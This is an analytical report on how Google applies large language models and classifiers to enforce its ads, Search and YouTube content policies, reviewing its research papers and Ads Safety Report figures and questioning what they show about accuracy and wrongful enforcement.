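# Google Trust &amp; Safety's use of large language models to enforce content policies

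## How Google enforces its content policies and where language models fit

Google publishes rules about what people may advertise through it, rank in its web search results or post on its video site, YouTube. Both people and software enforce these rules. Much of the software consists of classifiers, which are models that sort items into categories such as "breaks this policy" and "does not". Since 2023 Google has also described work with large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text, and often images, and which people can instruct in ordinary language. Gemini is Google's main family of LLMs.

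Google describes the models it uses for enforcement differently across products. It credits Gemini by name for ads and mentions LLMs without naming one for Search. YouTube's help pages refer to "machine learning", a term that also covers many models that are not LLMs.

### What Google polices, and which teams do it

Google's *Advertising policies* ban some content, such as counterfeit goods, and allow other content with limits, such as alcohol and gambling. They also forbid advertisers to misrepresent who they are or what they sell, and set editorial and technical standards for ads and the pages they lead to. In a March 2025 clarification, Google (2025) listed assets (the headlines, images and other parts of an ad), destinations and accounts, as well as ads, among the things it removes.

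In Search, Google mostly deals with pages that other people host. It cannot delete them, but it controls where they appear in its results. Its spam policies for web search prohibit cloaking (showing one page to the search engine and another to visitors) and "scaled content abuse" (producing many low-value pages to manipulate rankings, with or without generative AI), among other practices. Sites that break these policies may rank lower or disappear from the results.

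YouTube's Community Guidelines cover videos, comments and whole channels, and rule out pornography, incitement to violence, harassment and hate speech, among other things.

Several teams share this work. Google's white paper *Tackling scams and fraud together* (2024) describes Trust & Safety teams that set common definitions of fraud and unified procedures across products. Advertising has its own group, and AFP's *Google says AI helped it thwart billions of 'bad ads'* (2026) quotes Keerat Sharma, the vice president of ads privacy and safety. Search has a spam removal team. YouTube had separate Trust & Safety leaders who met weekly with the people overseeing moderators' quality, according to Google (2022). YouTube also has an "Intelligence Desk" that watches the news, social media and user reports for new kinds of abuse. Google's *Information and content that you can trust*, a page whose other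 figures date from 2022 and 2023, puts the number of reviewers across all its products at about 20,000. None of these documents explains where the central teams' authority ends and a product team's begins, so it is often unclear who runs a given model.

### From submission to appeal

When an advertiser submits an ad, automated systems check its text, keywords, images and video, the page it links to, and the account's history of violations, according to Google's *How automation is used in content moderation*. Most ads get a decision within one business day. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* reports that by the end of 2025 Google was instantly reviewing most new Responsive Search Ads, a format in which Google combines headlines and descriptions supplied by the advertiser.

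If the system identifies a violation, it can remove the ad automatically. If the decision needs more context, the system sends the ad to trained operators and analysts. Their decisions then become training data, so the models can learn a reviewer's consistent mistakes. The advertiser may lose the ad or the account. Google's *Taking action to maintain safety*, which covers all the company's products, allows appeals "in certain circumstances" and states that Google will review them, but doesn't specify whether a person or a system conducts the review.

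YouTube is more specific. Its systems scan a video or comment as soon as the user tries to publish it, and compare uploads with digital fingerprints of material that YouTube has already removed. YouTube says its systems may decide alone when they have "a high degree of confidence" in a violation, but that in the majority of cases they only flag the content for a trained reviewer. When a user reports a video, a person always looks at it before YouTube acts. Penalties build up, as YouTube explains in its enforcement FAQ:

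- A first violation normally brings a warning, and the next one a strike, which stops the channel from posting for a week.
- A second strike stops it for two weeks.
- Three strikes within 90 days end the channel. A single case of severe abuse can do the same.

YouTube says a human reviews every appeal against a content decision.

Search has no such submission step, because Google finds web pages itself. Google's *Detecting spam to bring you relevant and reliable results* reports that it finds 40 billion spammy pages every day. Automated systems handle the vast majority of spam, and the removal team reviews some of the rest by hand and can impose a "manual action". The site's owner can then fix the problem and file a reconsideration request. The usual remedy in Search is therefore to show that the violation has been fixed, whereas a YouTube appeal disputes that a violation occurred.

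### Keyword rules, classifiers and language models

Suppose Google wants to stop ads that promise impossible investment returns. A keyword rule might block every ad containing "guaranteed profit". The rule is fast and takes little computation, but a scammer can evade it by changing a letter, and it will also block a bank's ad warning about "guaranteed profit" scams.

A trained classifier learns from examples instead of relying on a list of words. People label thousands of ads as violating or acceptable, and training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The written policy affects the model only through those labels. According to YouTube's *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the European Union's disinformation code, a small group of experienced moderators first tests new enforcement guidelines. If they reach very high accuracy, YouTube extends the test to moderators with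 other backgrounds and languages, and may revise the guidelines. The findings then help train the machine-learning models, which YouTube also tests. This process takes time, and a substantial policy change can require new labels and training.

An operator can put a policy and an ad into an LLM's prompt and ask whether the ad breaks the policy. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe et al., 2026) calls this "zero-shot" classification when the prompt contains no examples and "few-shot" when it contains labelled examples, typically three to five. When the policy changes, the operator has to reword the prompt but may not have to retrain the model. Precise definitions of the forbidden conduct make verdicts more consistent, but small changes to a prompt can flip the verdict on the same sentence.

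LLMs also cost more to run because they produce their output one piece at a time. Kath and colleagues cite research in which a leading model cost orders of magnitude more per decision than small models trained for the task. Few platforms could afford that for every item. Kath and colleagues favour using small, fast models for most content and keeping the LLM for ambiguous cases.

Google's own comparison, in its April 2026 post on ads, is less complete. The company contrasted Gemini with "earlier keyword-based systems" and said its latest models better understand intent. But it also said its teams "have long used advanced AI" against scammers, so trained classifiers are the harder and more relevant comparison. Beating a keyword list shows little about whether an LLM beats a trained classifier. Google also lists account age, behavioural cues and campaign patterns among the signals the models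 analyse, so the wording of the ad is only part of the evidence.

Google (2025) said that its Search classifiers use machine learning, and that AI and LLMs had helped it analyse large quantities of text for subtle linguistic patterns in scams. It did not say which parts of this work the LLMs do. Google's documentation describes SpamBrain, its main named system against search spam, only as "AI-based".

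### Four jobs for a language model

LLMs can be used for more than judging items. Kath and colleagues at Google divide the handling of abuse into four stages and collect research on LLMs at each.

**Labelling.** An LLM can label raw examples, or write new ones, to train a classifier that costs less to run. In one experiment the survey covers, three LLMs voted on each item and produced 48,330 labels for media bias. Classifiers trained on those labels performed about as well as classifiers trained on experts' labels, and better than the LLMs that produced them. However, the labels reproduce the systematic errors of the model that made them. Models tuned mainly to follow instructions tend to miss abuse, while models tuned on human feedback tend to flag too much content as abuse.

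During detection, the LLM classifies live content, ideally the sarcastic, coded or culturally specific items that smaller models get wrong. The main risk for users is over-flagging. Developers train general-purpose LLMs to avoid harmful material, so these models may mark harmless discussions of historical violence or medicine as unsafe when used as classifiers.

**Review and appeals.** An LLM can summarise a long comment thread or video transcript for a moderator, point to the relevant policy clause and draft the explanation sent to the user. In an appeal, it can collect the user's account for a human to read. However, the reasons an LLM gives may not be what produced its verdict. Kath and colleagues cite evidence that moderators accept wrong explanations more often when they are fluent, which weakens human review as a check on the LLM.

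Staff can use an LLM to audit their own system, either by attacking it with difficult cases or by searching past decisions for bias against particular groups. One study in the survey tested how models treated 1,266 identity groups and found systematic harms to marginalised ones.

The survey reviews published literature and contains no information on which of these uses Google has adopted. Several of its results come from related tasks, such as sorting banking queries. Kath and colleagues mainly offer a framework for research, but Help Net Security's headline, *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*, presents it as a finding about current practice, which a reader could easily take as a description of Google. Separate research by Google engineers on reviewing ad images is better evidence of what the company has built.

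### The prototypes of 2023 and 2024

Amanda Storey, a senior director of Trust and Safety at Google, described a prototype that used LLMs to help find abusive content at scale (*Our ongoing work to fight misinformation online*, remarks delivered in Brussels, 26 October 2023). Storey said the aim was to build and train a model for a specific kind of abuse "in a matter of days — instead of weeks or months". The model's findings would go automatically to enforcement teams. Storey did not name the LLM and said that testing continued.

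Google aimed to use LLMs to build detectors faster. Speed matters most when a new scam or rumour appears and no labelled examples exist, but a shorter build time doesn't show how accurately the finished detector would judge each item. Some coverage presented the aim as already achieved, such as IT World Canada's report that Google "can now" build such models in days. That December, Google was still "experimenting" with LLMs for faster enforcement, according to Futurum Group's *Google Announces Strategies to Combat Misuse of AI In 2024 Elections*.

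A year after the Brussels speech, Laurie Richardson, the vice president of Trust & Safety, repeated the sentence about days instead of weeks or months in a keynote at Google's Responsible AI Summit in Paris. Renaissance Numérique's *Responsible AI Summit* (2024) dates the event to 3 October 2024, and Google published the text the next day as *Our ongoing work to build and deploy responsible AI* (2024). Richardson added two examples, counterfeit goods and Russian disinformation about the invasion of Ukraine. She also said that an LLM can take a single insight from an abuse analyst and generate thousands of variations, which are then used to train classifiers. This is the labelling job described above, in which the LLM produces training data and a different model checks the content.

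Richardson, too, described prototypes being tested "to meet rigorous accuracy standards". Neither published text gives an accuracy figure or the number of detectors Google had built this way.

### Precision, recall and wrongful enforcement

Accuracy in enforcement includes both precision, the share of flagged items that break the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking items that the system flags.

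Suppose advertisers submit 10,000 ads, of which 100 break the rules. The system flags 120 ads, and 90 of those are real violations. Its precision is 90 out of 120, or 75%, and its recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. It misses 10 bad ads and flags 30 compliant ones, which leads to wrongful enforcement, meaning action against an item or account that broke no rule. Those 30 are only 0.3% of the 9,900 compliant ads, so the system correctly clears 99.7% of them, even though a quarter of its flags are wrong. When violations are rare, precision can be poor even if the system wrongly flags only a small share of compliant items.

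Operators can raise precision by accepting lower recall, or the reverse. If the system acts only when its confidence is very high, it might flag 70 ads and be right about 68, which raises precision to 97% but lowers recall to 68%. YouTube automates only high-confidence decisions and sends the rest to people, which can limit that loss of recall. Researchers often combine the two measures in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is about 0.82 for the system with 120 flags. For comparison, Kath and colleagues cite F1 scores above 0.75 for OpenAI's GPT-4, given only a prompt, on standard tests of abusive language.

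Recall is harder to measure than precision because nobody has a list of the violations the system missed. Someone has to check a sample of all content to estimate it. YouTube does something similar for its Violative View Rate, the estimated share of views that go to videos it should have removed. The measure excludes spam, and its margin of error doesn't account for mistakes by the people who rate the sample.

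Google enforces its policies at such a large scale that even a low error rate would affect many people. It suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts in 2025. If, hypothetically, 1% of those suspensions were wrong, Google would have wrongly suspended 249,000 accounts. YouTube terminated roughly 12 million channels in the same year, according to Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns after reporting 12 million channel terminations*. An error rate of one in a thousand would mean 12,000 wrongful terminations. Termination removes all of a channel's videos, and the creator must wait a year before applying for a new channel.

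YouTube has said that it upholds the "vast majority" of terminations on appeal and has acknowledged "a handful" of mistakes, Search Engine Journal reported. These statements do not establish an error rate, because reversals leave out mistaken terminations that the owner did not appeal or that the reviewer wrongly upheld. YouTube reviews only one appeal per termination, according to PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals*.

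## Google's published research on reviewing ads with language models

Google engineers have published several papers and posts about using LLMs to review ads. These are more detailed than the company's announcements, although most cover a single policy or type of ad. One of the earliest describes a system for image ads that sends only about one image in a thousand to an LLM.

### From 400 million images to 400,000

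In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024) ruled out running an LLM on every image ad because of the cost. Human labels for training a small model were also expensive, so the team adapted an existing Google LLM to one policy and built a pipeline to choose which images it would review. The paper does not name the model, so the results cannot be credited to Gemini.

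The "Non-Family Safe" policy covers sexually suggestive images, sexual merchandise and nudity. A 2021 notice from Google replaced that name with "Moderately restricted" in the public rules, but Google's engineers kept using the old one. Google's current *Sexual content* policy page allows some of this material in search ads, depending on the user's age, local law and search settings, but not in image ads. If the LLM wrongly flags an acceptable image ad, it could therefore stop the ad from running at all.

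The pipeline first looks for likely violations. It converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images, and selects images whose embeddings are close to that of a known violation. It also collects images from accounts with a record of violations and, in some cases, images that a non-LLM model that uses less compute scores as suspicious. Many false alarms are acceptable at this step because the LLM checks the images afterwards.

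The pipeline then drops images that the LLM reviewed on earlier days, duplicates within the current batch, inactive images and images that already have a label. It takes a varied sample of the rest so that the LLM doesn't review many versions of the same picture.

Policy experts wrote the prompt by testing questions such as "Does the image contain sexually suggestive content?" on a small labelled dataset and keeping the wording that worked best. The engineers combined it with a "soft prompt", a short sequence of numbers with no readable meaning, which they trained on labelled examples to make the LLM's answers more accurate. The system converts each answer into a yes or no label. The team had to write the prompt and train the soft prompt only once for the policy, but a substantial policy change would presumably require doing both again.

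The last step is label propagation. The system stores selected images that the LLM has labelled and gives each one's label to its near-duplicates without sending those to the LLM. All the labelled images then return to the start of the pipeline as known examples for finding the next round of candidates. Qiao and colleagues found that embeddings combining different kinds of content, such as images and text, worked better for this matching than embeddings of a single kind, but they give no figures for the difference.

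Google researchers ran the pipeline on 400 million ad images collected over 30 days, and the LLM reviewed about 400,000 of them. Propagation doubled the number of ads with a "yes" label. The full pipeline labelled about twice as many images as a non-LLM model, with higher precision, and helped remove more than 15% of the violating impressions among image ads under this policy. If both comparisons count the same kind of item, the LLM itself found only about as many violations as the non-LLM model, and propagation added the rest.

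The two-page paper contains no absolute figures for precision or recall, so the doubling of recall could be a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%. The doubling shows only that the older model caught no more than about half of the violations. The selection step also limits recall, because a new kind of violation from an account with a clean record may never reach the LLM. A test on sexual images doesn't show how well the method would detect scams, whose pictures may look harmless. Qiao and colleagues said they were extending the method to other policies and to video, text and landing pages.

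### How one wrong label spreads

Suppose a shop sells bras for women who have had a mastectomy, and the LLM wrongly labels its photo of a model wearing one as sexually suggestive. The shop has 40 other ads with the same photo, each with a different crop or price. The system matches them to the stored image and gives them the same label, so one mistake blocks 41 ads.

The LLM's accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of the whole system. Suppose the LLM labels 100 images as violations and is right about 95 of them. Propagation adds another 100 ads, in line with the doubling Qiao and colleagues reported. If wrong labels spread at the same rate as correct ones, precision stays at 95%. But if 40 of the added ads belong to the bra shop and the other 60 are real violations, only 155 of the 200 labels are right, and precision falls to 77.5%.

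The feedback loop can make this worse, because the shop's photo now counts as a known violation and the pipeline looks for similar images, including those from competing shops. The LLM still reviews them, but it may well repeat its mistake on a similar picture. The LLM won't normally review the original photo again, because the pipeline skips images that have already been reviewed.

Appeals may correct only part of the damage. Advertisers can appeal single ads or batches from an ad group or campaign, and a successful appeal lifts the decision for the ads included in it, according to Google's *Fix a disapproved ad or appeal a policy decision*. The shop would have to appeal all 41 ads, and a competitor using the same manufacturer's photo would have to file its own appeal. Advertisers must contact customer support after three failed appeals for an ad and, since 21 July 2026, to contest decisions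 more than six months old.

Google does not explain whether a successful appeal also corrects the stored label. If the label stays unchanged, the photo could trigger the same decision the next time someone uploads it. To correct the error fully, Google would have to trace the copied labels back to the original image and reverse them together.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, failed to do this with a simpler system. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, described the case in its ruling *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). A human reviewer had mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence to a bank of prohibited images, and software then removed matching posts. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210. The reversals triggered an internal alert, but the cartoon was still in the bank about a month later, when the Board took up the case. The Board recommended that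 Meta recheck any banked image that leads to many successful appeals. Meta's system matched digital fingerprints without an LLM, but label propagation carries the same risk.

### Judging the whole advertiser

A reviewer who knew what the bra shop sold would be less likely to misread its photo. In *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety*, Wallace, Dogra and colleagues (2024) tried to give an LLM that kind of context. They used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to judge whole advertisers under the same Non-Family Safe policy. They mainly wanted to identify good advertisers whose ads the existing classifiers flagged too often.

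To limit costs, the team ran Gemini only on advertisers whose ads the classifiers seemed to over-flag. For each one, the system built a profile from targeting information, signals about the advertiser's web domain and a selection of ads, including known false positives. It added information from the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about companies, people and things, where available. The prompt contained the profile, a description of the policy and examples of what it does and does not cover. Gemini's task was to summarise the advertiser, describe its products and decide whether it was violating the policy. Gemini could also use what it had learned about the brand in training, which probably helps well-known companies more than small or new ones.

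The team labelled several hundred advertisers by hand, used two groups to improve the prompt and kept a third group for the final check. After two rounds of changes, Gemini reached 95% accuracy, with 97% precision and 95% recall in identifying good advertisers. A "positive" here is an advertiser that follows the rules, whereas in enforcement it usually means a violator. About 3 in 100 of the advertisers that Gemini cleared were violating the policy, and it failed to clear about 5 in 100 of the good ones.

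The test was small, and Wallace and colleagues give no results for the existing classifiers on the same advertisers, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The three percentages imply that roughly 60% of the advertisers in the test were good. In a group with more violators, the same error rates would produce lower precision. The team doesn't report deploying the system or explain how a verdict on an advertiser would affect its individual ads. If Google applied the verdict to all of them, one mistake could affect even more ads than a wrong label on a photo.

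### Training on fewer, better labels

Google also fine-tunes LLMs, training them further for a particular task. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a way to choose which examples experts should label.

An LLM first sorts ads into categories, such as clickbait and benign, using only a prompt. The system then groups similar ads within each category and looks for groups from different categories that overlap, which suggests that the LLM is confusing those categories. It sends experts pairs of ads that are very similar but have different labels, then uses some of their answers to fine-tune the model and the rest to test it. The process repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

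Krause and Chang do not use precision and recall, because many decisions in ad safety are ambiguous even to policy experts. They use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when violations are rare. If two people each mark 5% of ads as clickbait at random, they will agree on 90.5% of the ads. Actual agreement of 95% would then give a kappa of only about 0.47.

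The experiments used two small Gemini models, Nano-1 with 1.8 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training) and Nano-2 with 3.25 billion. Each learned an easier and a harder task from either about 100,000 crowdsourced labels or roughly 250 to 450 expert labels.

| Agreement with experts (kappa) | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Other experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
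| Nano-1, crowdsourced labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Nano-1, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Nano-2, crowdsourced labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Nano-2, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Nano-1 did about as well with far fewer labels, while Nano-2 improved considerably, but neither model agreed with the experts nearly as well as the experts agreed with each other. About 40% of the expert-labelled ads were violations, compared with about 5% of the crowdsourced set, so part of the gain may come from this better balance rather than from the quality of the labels. The "10,000x" in the title refers to larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang report equal or better quality but no scores.

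The disagreement between experts also affects how to read the precision figures from 2024, because whether a label on a borderline ad counts as a mistake may depend on which expert checked it.

### What Google deployed later

The 2024 papers describe early models and are a poor guide to how Google reviews ads now. Qiao and colleagues reported results for images collected over a month, not for the instant reviews that Google later described for Responsive Search Ads. Two later papers describe live systems in which a relatively small model makes the decisions.

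*Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) deals with ads that are offensive only when they appear next to a particular search. Its example is an ad for a "Night Out Dress" that appears when someone searches for a dress for an 8-year-old's graduation. A Gemini model learns from human-labelled examples and then labels billions more. A much smaller model trains on those labels and filters ads just before the auction that decides which ones appear. It handles about 100 billion pairs of searches and ads a day and blocks roughly one in 10,000, which would be about 10 million.

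In a live experiment, the small model reduced the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% compared with an older classifier, without raising the false positive rate. To evaluate the results, Kumar and colleagues used another Gemini model with a different architecture, which was meant to reduce shared blind spots. They report that when its output differed from the decisions of human specialists on difficult cases, a panel of policy experts agreed with the model more often than with the specialists. Two models from the same family may still make some of the same errors. The system was designed mainly for English and other major languages.

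Kumar and colleagues use label propagation more cautiously than the 2024 pipeline did. They use it to find likely examples for training, which people or the larger Gemini model then label, so a bad match is less likely to block an ad directly.

For advertiser fraud, Google deployed a model that is not an LLM. Rajagopalan, Vronsky and colleagues (2025), in *ALF*, describe a model with about 322 million parameters that combines account and billing data with the text, images and video in ads. They left large generative models out of their comparison because running them on raw data such as image pixels would cost too much at Google's scale. The paper gives absolute results for three unnamed policies on financial abuse:

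| Policy | Precision, old model | Precision, ALF | Recall, old model | Recall, ALF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.3% | 99.8% | 85.7% | 92.4% |
| B | 80% | 88% | 35% | 37% |
| C | 99.2% | 99.5% | 21.0% | 64.0% |

ALF improved every figure, but it still missed 63% of violators under Policy B. The ads themselves contributed little to catching financial fraud, such as the use of stolen credit cards. When Rajagopalan and colleagues ran a further test using only account data, with all ad content removed, a combined measure of precision and recall fell from 0.910 to 0.898. For harm to users, such as phishing, it fell further, from 0.667 to 0.626. Reading ads better, which is the main thing an LLM offers, may therefore do little against payment fraud.

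## What Google reports about speed and accuracy

Google's engineering papers give precision and recall for a handful of ad policies. Each spring, Google also publishes an Ads Safety Report covering its whole ads business for the previous year. These reports mostly count enforcement actions. The reports for 2023 to 2025 contain one figure on wrongful enforcement, an 80% fall in incorrect suspensions, but don't give the starting number.

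### Three years of Ads Safety Reports

Lennox (2024) announced the 2023 results in *Our 2023 Ads Safety Report*. Google's *Ads Safety Report* for that year adds the number of restricted ads, which Google shows only to some users or in some places. Google's *Ads Safety Report* for 2024 and *2025 Ads Safety Report* continue the series.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads blocked or removed | 5.5 billion | 5.1 billion | 8.3 billion |
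| Ads restricted | 6.9 billion | 9.1 billion | 4.8 billion |
| Advertiser accounts suspended | 12.7 million | 39.2 million | 24.9 million |
| Scam-related ads blocked or removed | No single total | 415 million | 602 million |
| Scam-related accounts suspended | Not given | Over 5 million | 4 million |
| Publisher pages acted on | 2.1 billion | 1.3 billion | 480 million |
| Credited to LLMs or Gemini | LLMs: more precise decisions on some complex policies | LLMs: faster investigations, quicker recognition of new threats | Gemini: earlier blocking, more user reports handled, fewer incorrect suspensions |

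Google made modest claims for LLMs in 2023. Lennox, then head of ads privacy and safety, said older machine-learning models often needed hundreds of thousands, if not millions, of examples of violating content, while LLMs were quicker to recognise new financial trends and to tell a legitimate business from a get-rich-quick scheme. But Google had "only just begun" to use LLMs for ads safety and was just starting to bring in Gemini, so Gemini probably had little effect on that year's totals.

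In 2024 Google launched more than 50 enhancements to its LLMs and credited them with "more efficient and precise enforcement at scale". It did not list the enhancements or give precision figures from before and after. Rodriguez (2025), in *Our 2024 Ads Safety Report shows how we use AI*, added that the enhancements sped up complex investigations and helped Google spot signs of fraud, such as illegitimate payment details, during account setup. Google suspended 39.2 million accounts that year, the vast majority before they had shown an ad.

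According to the 2024 report, Google assembled more than 100 experts to counter scammers who were using AI-generated images and audio of public figures to promote fraud. Their countermeasures included a change to the misrepresentation policy that let Google suspend the advertisers responsible. Google then suspended over 700,000 accounts, and reports of this kind of scam ad fell by 90%. Google credits the team and the policy change for both results and does not mention LLMs. Lennox had said earlier that Google also trained its automated models to detect similar ads, but did not say what kind of models they were.

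The 90% figure is the fall in reports of these ads, and Google doesn't give the dates it compared. Lennox described a targeted campaign that began in late 2023 and ran into 2024, so Google may have measured the fall from an unusual peak. The defence may also miss impersonation of lesser-known people. Asked at a 2026 briefing whether Google could detect it, Keerat Sharma, Lennox's successor, said Google had "an evolving corpus of public figures" and answered "that's a maybe for now", according to Mir in *Google used Gemini to block 8.3 billion ads in 2025*.

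### Why the totals do not show accuracy

The number of blocked ads rises when detection improves, but also when scammers submit more ads, Google adds rules, or its systems block more legitimate ads by mistake. The total therefore doesn't measure the quality of detection. For example, the number of ads Google blocked or removed for misrepresentation fell from 206.5 million in 2023 to 146.9 million in 2024, the year of the 50 enhancements, then rose to 421.5 million in 2025.

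Suspension figures are also hard to interpret. Suspensions tripled in 2024, and Google presented that year's figures under the heading "a testament to AI's impact". They fell by 36% in 2025, and Google again credited AI, citing its precision.

Some of the changes may also come from how Google classifies its actions. PPC Land noticed that restricted ads fell by 4.3 billion in 2025 while blocked or removed ads rose by 3.2 billion, and suggested that Google's models might be blocking ads they would previously have restricted. Google has not confirmed this, and its breakdown by policy is too incomplete to show whether it's true. Restrictions rose in six of the seven categories that Google listed in both years, including financial services, gambling and alcohol. Almost all of the fall must therefore have come from categories that Google didn't list.

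The breakdown of blocked ads is also incomplete. The 16 categories for 2025 add up to about 5.3 billion, so at least 3 billion blocked ads fall outside them. The number may be higher, because Google warns that one ad can break several rules, which can make the categories add up to more than the total.

Google also reports on enforcement against publishers, the sites that carry its ads. It says that more than 90% of actions against individual pages in 2023 "started with" machine-learning models, including LLMs, and that AI models "contributed to" about 97% of them in 2024 and 2025. Neither figure separates LLMs from other models, and both would include pages penalised by mistake.

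### The claim that Google stopped 99% of bad ads early

In its April 2026 announcement, Google said that its systems caught over 99% of "policy-violating ads" before they ran. The full report applies that figure only to the 8.3 billion ads that Google "blocked or removed", over 99% of which it stopped before anyone saw them. The figure does not measure recall, because it excludes violating ads that Google never detected.

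Undetected ads could greatly lower the share of violating ads that Google stopped in time. If Google missed another billion in 2025, it would have stopped about 8.2 billion out of 9.3 billion in time, or 88%. Google publishes no estimate of how many it missed.

By Google's own count, up to 83 million ads could have run before Google removed them. Google doesn't say how many impressions they received, which could range from a few to millions per ad. MediaPost's *Google Is Not As Safe A Place To Advertise As TV* (2026) reports that the VAB, a trade group for television advertising, complained that Google has not disclosed how long scam ads were live or how many people saw them. The VAB wants advertisers to spend their money on television instead, but it is correct that Google hasn't disclosed this information.

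Google makes the same point about YouTube in its *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025), which compares two videos removed within 24 hours, one after 100 views and the other after a million. Both count as successes if the measure is removal within a day, although far more people saw the second. YouTube therefore prefers its Violative View Rate, which counts views. The Ads Safety Reports contain no equivalent for ads.

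It is also unclear whether 99% is an improvement, because Google gave no equivalent percentage for 2023 or 2024, saying only that it had kept billions of bad ads from showing. PPC Land called 99% a new benchmark compared with earlier years. Mir reported that Sharma described it as the benchmark Google had set "from 2025".

### Faster reviews and more user reports

When Google announced its 2023 results, it declined to tell reporters how fast its models identified bad accounts, according to MediaPost's *LLM Advanced Reasoning Let Google Quickly Suspend 12.7M Ad Accounts*. Two years later, Sharma said that new ads used to go into a queue and that a verdict could take many seconds or even minutes. Sharma said the new system takes milliseconds for Responsive Search Ads, Google's most common text format.

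Google says only that this covered a majority of new ones by the end of 2025, which could be 51% or 95%. It planned to add other formats in 2026. Google also doesn't say whether Gemini itself returns the verdict in those milliseconds. Google may instead use a smaller model trained on Gemini's labels, as Kumar and colleagues described for offensive pairs of searches and ads.

Faster review gives a scam ad less time to run and lets an honest advertiser correct a problem while still writing the ad. But a scammer can also use the quick feedback to try different wordings until one passes. Google has not published error rates for the old and new systems.

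Google says Gemini helped its teams act on more than four times as many user reports in 2025 as in 2024. It doesn't define "act", which could mean removing an ad or just closing the report after a review. It also doesn't say how many reports it received. If users sent four times as many because they saw more bad ads, Google could have acted on the same share as before. In 2024, Google had treated a fall in reports of impersonation scams as a sign of success. That fall and the 2025 rise can both be good news, but only if Google is handling a larger share of reports, or handling them better, and the published figures don't show that.

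### The fall in incorrect suspensions

Google first announced on 13 November 2025, in *We've significantly improved the accuracy of advertiser account suspensions*, that it had cut incorrect advertiser suspensions by over 80% after several months of work. It credited a combination of clearer policies, new uses of AI in detection, and better reviews and appeals. Google also said it was handling appeals 70% faster and resolving 99% of them within 24 hours.

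By April 2026 Google's explanation had narrowed. The full report attributes the 80% to the precision gained from Gemini's better understanding of an ad's intent. Sharma told reporters that the new systems are better at separating good from bad intent, which leaves fewer cases for human judgement. But EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers* reports that Sharma also credited advertiser verification, in which Google checks who an advertiser is. Gemini may well have helped, but Google has published nothing that separates its effect from that of the other changes.

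It is also unclear what counts as "incorrect". In November Google wrote that legitimate advertisers are sometimes suspended "because we didn't get it right or because they unintentionally violated a policy". If suspensions for unintentional violations count as incorrect, clearer rules could reduce the number without any change in the models. If Google counts only suspensions that it reversed on appeal, the figure leaves out businesses that gave up or lost an appeal they should have won. PPC Land pointed out that the announcement included neither a method nor absolute numbers, and the later report doesn't include them either.

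Google also doesn't say whether the number of incorrect suspensions fell by 80% or the error rate did. The difference matters because total suspensions fell as well, from 39.2 million to 24.9 million:

- If the number of errors fell by 80%, errors per suspension fell by about 69%, because Google made the remaining fifth of the errors in a smaller total.
- If errors per suspension fell by 80%, the number of errors fell by about 87%.

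Both calculations assume that Google compared the whole of 2025 with the whole of 2024. The November announcement referred to "the past several months", so the real baseline may be shorter.

Either result would be a large improvement, but the number of businesses still affected depends on the starting point. The error rates in the first column are hypothetical:

| Error rate in 2024 | Wrongful suspensions in 2024 | In 2025, if the number fell 80% | In 2025, if the rate fell 80% |
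|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 392,000 | 78,400 | 49,800 |
| 10% | 3.92 million | 784,000 | 498,000 |

Google also said it blocked a record number of ads while suspending fewer accounts because its AI catches bad ads earlier and more precisely, according to *Google is now targeting bad ads over bad actors*, a TechCrunch story reposted on a security forum.

Suspensions fell by 14.3 million, and fewer mistakes can explain only part of that unless Google had been making a great many. If 1% of the 2024 suspensions were mistaken, an 80% cut in errors would account for about 314,000 of the drop, or 2%. For the cut to explain the whole drop, about 17.9 million of the 2024 suspensions, or 46%, would have to have been mistaken, and Google has never suggested an error rate close to that.

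A change in the type of penalty more likely explains much of the rest. Sharma said that Google can now act "at the creative level", meaning against a particular ad. If Google blocks an ad where it would once have suspended the account, suspensions fall and blocked ads rise, whether or not its judgements have become more accurate. The scam figures fit this pattern, with 45% more ads blocked and about 20% fewer accounts suspended, but they would also fit fewer scammers each submitting more ads. A shift towards blocking ads would spare some honest businesses a suspension, but it could also leave some scammers with working accounts.

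### Scam pages in Search

For Search, Google credits LLMs only as part of a larger system. Google's *Fighting Scams on Search* (2025) states that advanced AI models, "including LLMs", helped Google catch 20 times as many scam pages before they reached Search. Google had spent three years improving its existing classifiers and building new systems that use LLMs.

Google's most specific claim is that when it identifies a scam in one language, LLMs allow it to train its systems to recognise the same scam in several others. Here the LLM helps train another system, which may be the one that decides what happens to a page.

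Bawa and Parakh (2025), in *How we're using AI to combat the latest scams*, repeated the twentyfold figure on Google's blog but credited only "AI-powered" systems and improved classifiers. The only LLM they named was Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the user's computer and helps Chrome warn about dangerous sites. They did not say that it helps remove scam pages from Search.

The twentyfold increase doesn't show what share of scam pages Google catches, because Google doesn't say how many existed. If it caught 50 out of 1,000 at the start and 1,000 out of 20,000 three years later, it would have caught 20 times as many pages but missed 95% both times. Google also gives inconsistent figures for the volume of scams. It begins its report by saying that Search blocks "billions of potentially scammy results every day", then puts the number of harmful and scam-related results at hundreds of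 millions a day. The first figure may include pages that Google only suspects are scams.

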